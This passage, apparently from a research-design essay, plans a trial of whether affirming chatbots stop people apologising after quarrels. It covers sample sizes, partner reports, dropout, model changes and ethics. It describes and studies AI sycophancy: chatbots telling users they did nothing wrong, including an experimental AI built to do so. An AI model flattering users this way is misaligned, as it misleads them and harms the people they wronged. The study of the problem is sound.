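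The order of the questions matters too. In *ASIDE*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built a system for couples to review an argument together. At first, it asked each person to interpret their partner's feelings before describing their own. Thinking about the partner sometimes softened people's emotions and made their accounts of their own feelings less accurate. Tom should therefore rate his own conduct before he describes Dana's point of view.

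### Hearing from the other person

Tom may say he apologised when Dana heard no apology. Blackie and McLean describe an experiment by Cameron and colleagues in which one partner in each couple wrote about something they had done wrong and the other wrote about the same incident as its victim. The wrongdoers played down their blame and the consequences, and saw more improvement in themselves and the relationship than their partners did. Because both partners described the same event, their accounts can't differ because they chose different incidents.

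Partners may also disagree about amends on the day they are made. In *How feeling forgiven by God shapes relationship repair*, Petrova (2026) describes a diary study by Ashley Tudder and Frank Fincham in which 82 religious couples filled in separate surveys every evening for two weeks. On days when people felt more forgiven by God than usual, they reported making more amends, but their partners didn't consistently notice any change that day. Chatbot approval could likewise make people describe their own amends more generously.

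Asking participants to imagine the other person's answer is no substitute for asking that person. Zhang and colleagues cite 25 experiments in which people understood someone better after asking for that person's view, but not after trying to imagine it.

Several studies have recruited both sides:

| Study | Pairs | What both people did |
|---|---|---|
| Tudder and Fincham | 82 couples | Two weeks of nightly surveys |
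| Worthington, Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics of Moral Repair* | 164 complete couples | Three surveys after one partner reported a wrongdoing |
| *Examining the trajectory of relational conflict* | 312 couples | A 44-day diary around a bar exam |
| *A Blueprint for Connection* (2026) | 405 couples | Assessments while using a relationship app |

All of these studies involved couples, so they are little help in predicting how many friends or colleagues would take part. Even the largest had far fewer pairs than the 7,400 needed here. The main outcome therefore has to come from the participant's own report, with the other person's report as a check.

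The study can follow the method in *The Impact of Guilt on Interpersonal Relationships* (Teneva, 2019), which had wrongdoers identify an incident and then asked both them and the person they wronged about it. Participants should decide before randomisation whether researchers may contact the other person. Users whose conduct the AI has affirmed might be less willing to allow contact, so asking later could skew the sample.

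Researchers should then ask the other person for separate consent and keep each person's answers from the other. The invitation shouldn't repeat the participant's account or mention that anyone thinks an apology is due. It could still affect the quarrel, since Dana might take it as a sign that Tom cares or be angry that he told strangers about her. Researchers should therefore send it only after the participant's two-week survey, so that it can't affect the main outcome. Inviting a random half of the eligible people would show whether the invitation changes what happens by three months.

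Many of the people asked whether they received an apology won't reply, perhaps because they are still angry. If 600 of 1,000 people reply and half of them say they received an apology, the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The replies are more useful for checking how often the other person confirms a participant's claim to have apologised. If confirmation is rarer in the affirming group, self-reports understate the damage.

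The questions should cover compensation and other amends as well as apologies. *Conciliatory gestures promote forgiveness and reduce anger in humans* followed 337 people who had recently been harmed by someone close to them. They tended to forgive sooner and feel less angry if the other person had apologised or offered compensation. The study was correlational, so people may also have apologised more readily to those who seemed ready to forgive.

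The two people also influence each other. Worthington and colleagues found that victims' forgiveness was directly associated with a decline in how much offenders worked through what they had done. If Dana forgives Tom quickly, he may stop thinking about what he did. Her response may also depend on what the AI led him to say, so researchers shouldn't adjust for her response. If both people sign up, only one should get a study AI, and the analysis should treat them as a single case.

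### An AI that hears both sides

A later study could test whether an AI does better when both people use it. In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, a woman complained that her partner had consulted a chatbot, which had only his side of their quarrel and made it worse. She warned that when partners each consult their own chatbot, the result is "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other."

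The ASIDE system starts from a couple's text messages and replays their argument as a scene with two pixel-art characters. An AI fills thought bubbles with guesses at what each person was thinking. Each partner corrects their own bubbles and then writes what they believe the other was thinking, without seeing the other's edits. When both have finished, they watch the scene together and see where they misread each other.

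Ten couples tried ASIDE on real conflicts and described being able to step back and observe their own argument. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ASIDE leads to more apologies than an ordinary conversation. There is some reason to run a test with one, because Quinney, Wenzel and colleagues argue in *Transformative Moral Repair Following Interpersonal Transgressions* that relationships are more likely to grow stronger after a wrong if both partners reflect on it together. But ASIDE needs two willing people, so it can't help while Dana refuses to answer Tom's messages.

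### How many people the study needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², or about 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| Effect to detect (d) | Reason for choosing it | People per group |
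|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | Repair intention in the live chat, affirming against disapproving AI | 232 |
| 0.15 | Smallest effect of interest in the warning-label experiment | 698 |
| 0.10 | Cautious target for affirmation against a neutral AI | 1,570 |

The live-chat figure is a poor target because half or more of that effect may have come from criticism. A study with 232 people per group that compared the affirming AI with a neutral one could easily miss a real effect and seem to refute the claim.

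Adjusting for baseline ratings reduces the number of participants needed. If baseline ratings correlate with later ratings at r = 0.5, they explain a quarter of the variation (r²), so the study needs three quarters as many people. Detecting an effect of d = 0.10 then takes about 1,180 people per group. If 15.7% drop out, as in the AI groups of the three-week trial, the study has to enroll about 1,400 per group (1,180 ÷ 0.843).

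That dropout rate is realistic for three months. Of the 400 people who completed Blackie and McLean's first survey, 346 answered the next one three months later, a loss of 13.5%. By the end of a year, 34% had dropped out, although participants were paid £10 or $10 for each survey. A year-long study would need a much larger starting sample.

Actual apologies need a different formula, because each person either apologises or doesn't. If the rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, each group needs

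7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take 7.85 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. Allowing for dropout raises that to about 1,850 per group, or 7,400 across the four groups. Baseline ratings help less here, since nobody has apologised when they enrol. Detecting a fall from 50% to 47%, which is closer to the rough estimate of d = 0.07 for actual amends, would take about 4,350 people per group even without dropout.

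Akbulut and colleagues designed their five-day trial to detect an effect of 0.30 and aimed for 380 people per group. That suited their questions about personalised chatbots, but a study of apologies with groups that size would have about a 28% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10.

The study needs fewer people if it compares each person with themselves. If everyone discusses one quarrel with an affirming AI and another with a neutral one, it needs 15.7 × (1 − r) ÷ d² people, where r is the correlation between people's ratings of the two quarrels. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.15, that is about 490 people, compared with a total of nearly 1,400 for two separate groups. This reduction applies only to ratings taken soon after each chat.

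Paying participants in the recommended study would cost about $200,000. This assumes each person spends an hour and a half on the study at $12 an hour, the median rate in the three-week trial, and gets the same $10 completion bonus as in that trial. Payments to the panel and the other people in the quarrels would be extra. If two raters each spent three minutes on each of 10,000 accounts, the rating would take another 1,000 hours of work.

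### Keeping everyone in the analysis

The analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, including people who quit the chat after two messages, people who didn't notice that their AI was agreeing with them, and people in the writing group who asked ChatGPT instead. This approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, may dilute the effect, but it keeps the groups comparable.

Researchers often exclude people who fail an attention check or don't notice how the AI behaved, which Montgomery and colleagues say can bias an experiment. For instance, someone who wants to hear that they were right may not notice flattery, so excluding people who miss it would remove those it affects most. Researchers should run attention checks before randomisation and use participants' ratings of the AI only to describe how the groups differed.

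Excluding people who miss a session carries the same risk. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't complete a daily session in time, and reported 992 participants and 4,960 conversations, or five each. If one version of their chatbot bored people more than another, the people who remained in the group using it would have been unusually patient.

The three-week trial analysed people in the groups they were assigned to, using a statistical method that includes the answers each person gave before dropping out. The method assumes that the recorded answers account for any relevant differences between those who left and those who stayed. In a study of apologies, this assumption could be wrong if people stop answering because they are ashamed of having done nothing. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis under more pessimistic assumptions, such as that nobody who dropped out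 of the affirming group apologised.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that 10% of the no-AI group dropped out of the trial, compared with 15.7% of the AI groups. The paper found no significant difference in dropout, but its p-value of 0.36 is consistent with a test that compared only the three AI groups. The no-AI group had only two surveys to complete, which may explain its lower dropout. Giving all four groups the same surveys and a task of similar length should reduce the gap.

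The researchers should preregister one main comparison, the affirming AI against the neutral one. If they test the affirming AI against no AI only when the first result is significant, they don't need a larger sample. Treating both comparisons as equally important, with a stricter significance threshold for each, would require about 21% more people.

### When the model changes

Recruiting thousands of people with recent quarrels could take a year, and a company may change or withdraw its model in that time. The experiments that included the three-week trial ran from January to April 2026 and used a single version of GPT-4o from November 2024. This kept the AIs constant, but the model was already more than a year old when they began.

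An open-weight model run on the researchers' own computers would stay available for as long as they need it. It might behave differently from the chatbots most people use, so the researchers should give the baseline accounts to both the model and current products and compare their replies.

If researchers can't avoid changing models during the study, they should switch all three AIs on the same day. Randomising people in small blocks, such as ten to each group out of every 40 who enrol, spreads the old and new models evenly across the groups. A provider comparing its own versions should keep both running until the last person has finished the chats. Otherwise, a difference between versions could reflect when people took part.

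### Assigning advice that may be wrong

The protocol selects people who owe an apology and then has an AI tell a quarter of them that they did nothing wrong. This makes the test more sensitive but also makes harm more likely. If Tom loses Dana's friendship because of the study, an explanation three months later won't restore it.

Experiments of this kind have precedents. Stanford's ethics board approved the warning-label experiment, for which Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people to discuss a real dispute with an affirming AI. But those participants had a single conversation and could discuss any past dispute, whereas this study would intervene while people are still deciding what to do.

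The risk is easier to justify if the affirming AI is no more one-sided than popular chatbots, since many participants would otherwise consult one of those. Researchers would then have to accept a smaller effect. They should limit the study to everyday quarrels and exclude conflicts over things like custody, infidelity, or money someone needs to live on. None of the AIs should advise cutting off contact or discourage someone who has already decided to apologise.

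A pilot can reveal problems that the instructions don't cover. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and found that their model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed the instructions for every group. In a study of quarrels, people should also monitor the chats for threats or distress, and an independent committee should be able to stop the study early.

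The consent form could explain that the AIs have different styles, that some may side with participants even when they are wrong, and that nobody should rely on the replies. This disclosure probably wouldn't spoil the result, because a similar notice in the warning-label experiment had no detectable effect on people's ratings of their own conduct. The form can leave out which AI each person will get.

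Debriefing should tell participants which AI they used and what instructions it had, and present any of the other person's side that the AI may have left out. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who dropped out, and let them ask for their data to be deleted. Debriefing dropouts is especially important here because someone who leaves after one affirming chat may still be acting on it. Researchers should report how many people in each group delete their data, since people who are embarrassed about not apologising may be the most likely to do so.

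Debriefing participants early limits the harm but may end the effect that the three-month survey is meant to measure. One compromise is to debrief a random half of each group right after the two-week survey and the rest at three months. Comparing the halves would show whether debriefing leads people to apologize late. The half not yet debriefed would number about 780 per group after dropout, enough to detect a difference of seven percentage points. An ethics board might reasonably insist on debriefing everyone at two weeks, but then the study couldn't show how long the effect lasts without correction.

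### What the results would mean

The researchers should decide in advance the smallest fall in the apology rate that would matter. With 1,560 people per group at the end of the study, the margin of error for a difference in apology rates is about 3.5 percentage points. If they set this threshold at five points, as the table assumes, and find no difference between the groups, they can rule out a fall that large.

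| Result | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| The affirming group feels more in the right and apologises less than the neutral and no-AI groups, and the gap remains at three months | Confirmed: approval prevents apologies |
| The affirming group apologises less at two weeks but catches up by three months | Smaller: approval delays apologies |
| The affirming group feels more in the right, but any fall in apologies is under five points | Smaller: approval changes opinions more than behaviour |
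| The affirming group matches the no-AI group, while people with the neutral or challenging AI apologise more | Smaller: affirming chatbots miss a chance to help but don't make people worse |
| The affirming group matches both the neutral and no-AI groups on rightness, and the study rules out a five-point fall in apologies | Refuted for everyday quarrels and two weeks of use |

If the affirming group apologises less but feels no more in the right, the AI does harm in some way other than making users feel justified, perhaps because its replies leave out the other person or include advice to wait. Training a model to stop endorsing bad behaviour might then do little good, and developers would have to change what its replies include about the other person or about what to do next.

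The result could also be inconclusive. An estimated fall of three points, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, would be compatible with both no effect and a fall of more than six points. Researchers should plan for this by publishing the data and keeping the panel, so that another team can repeat the study with new quarrels and combine the results.
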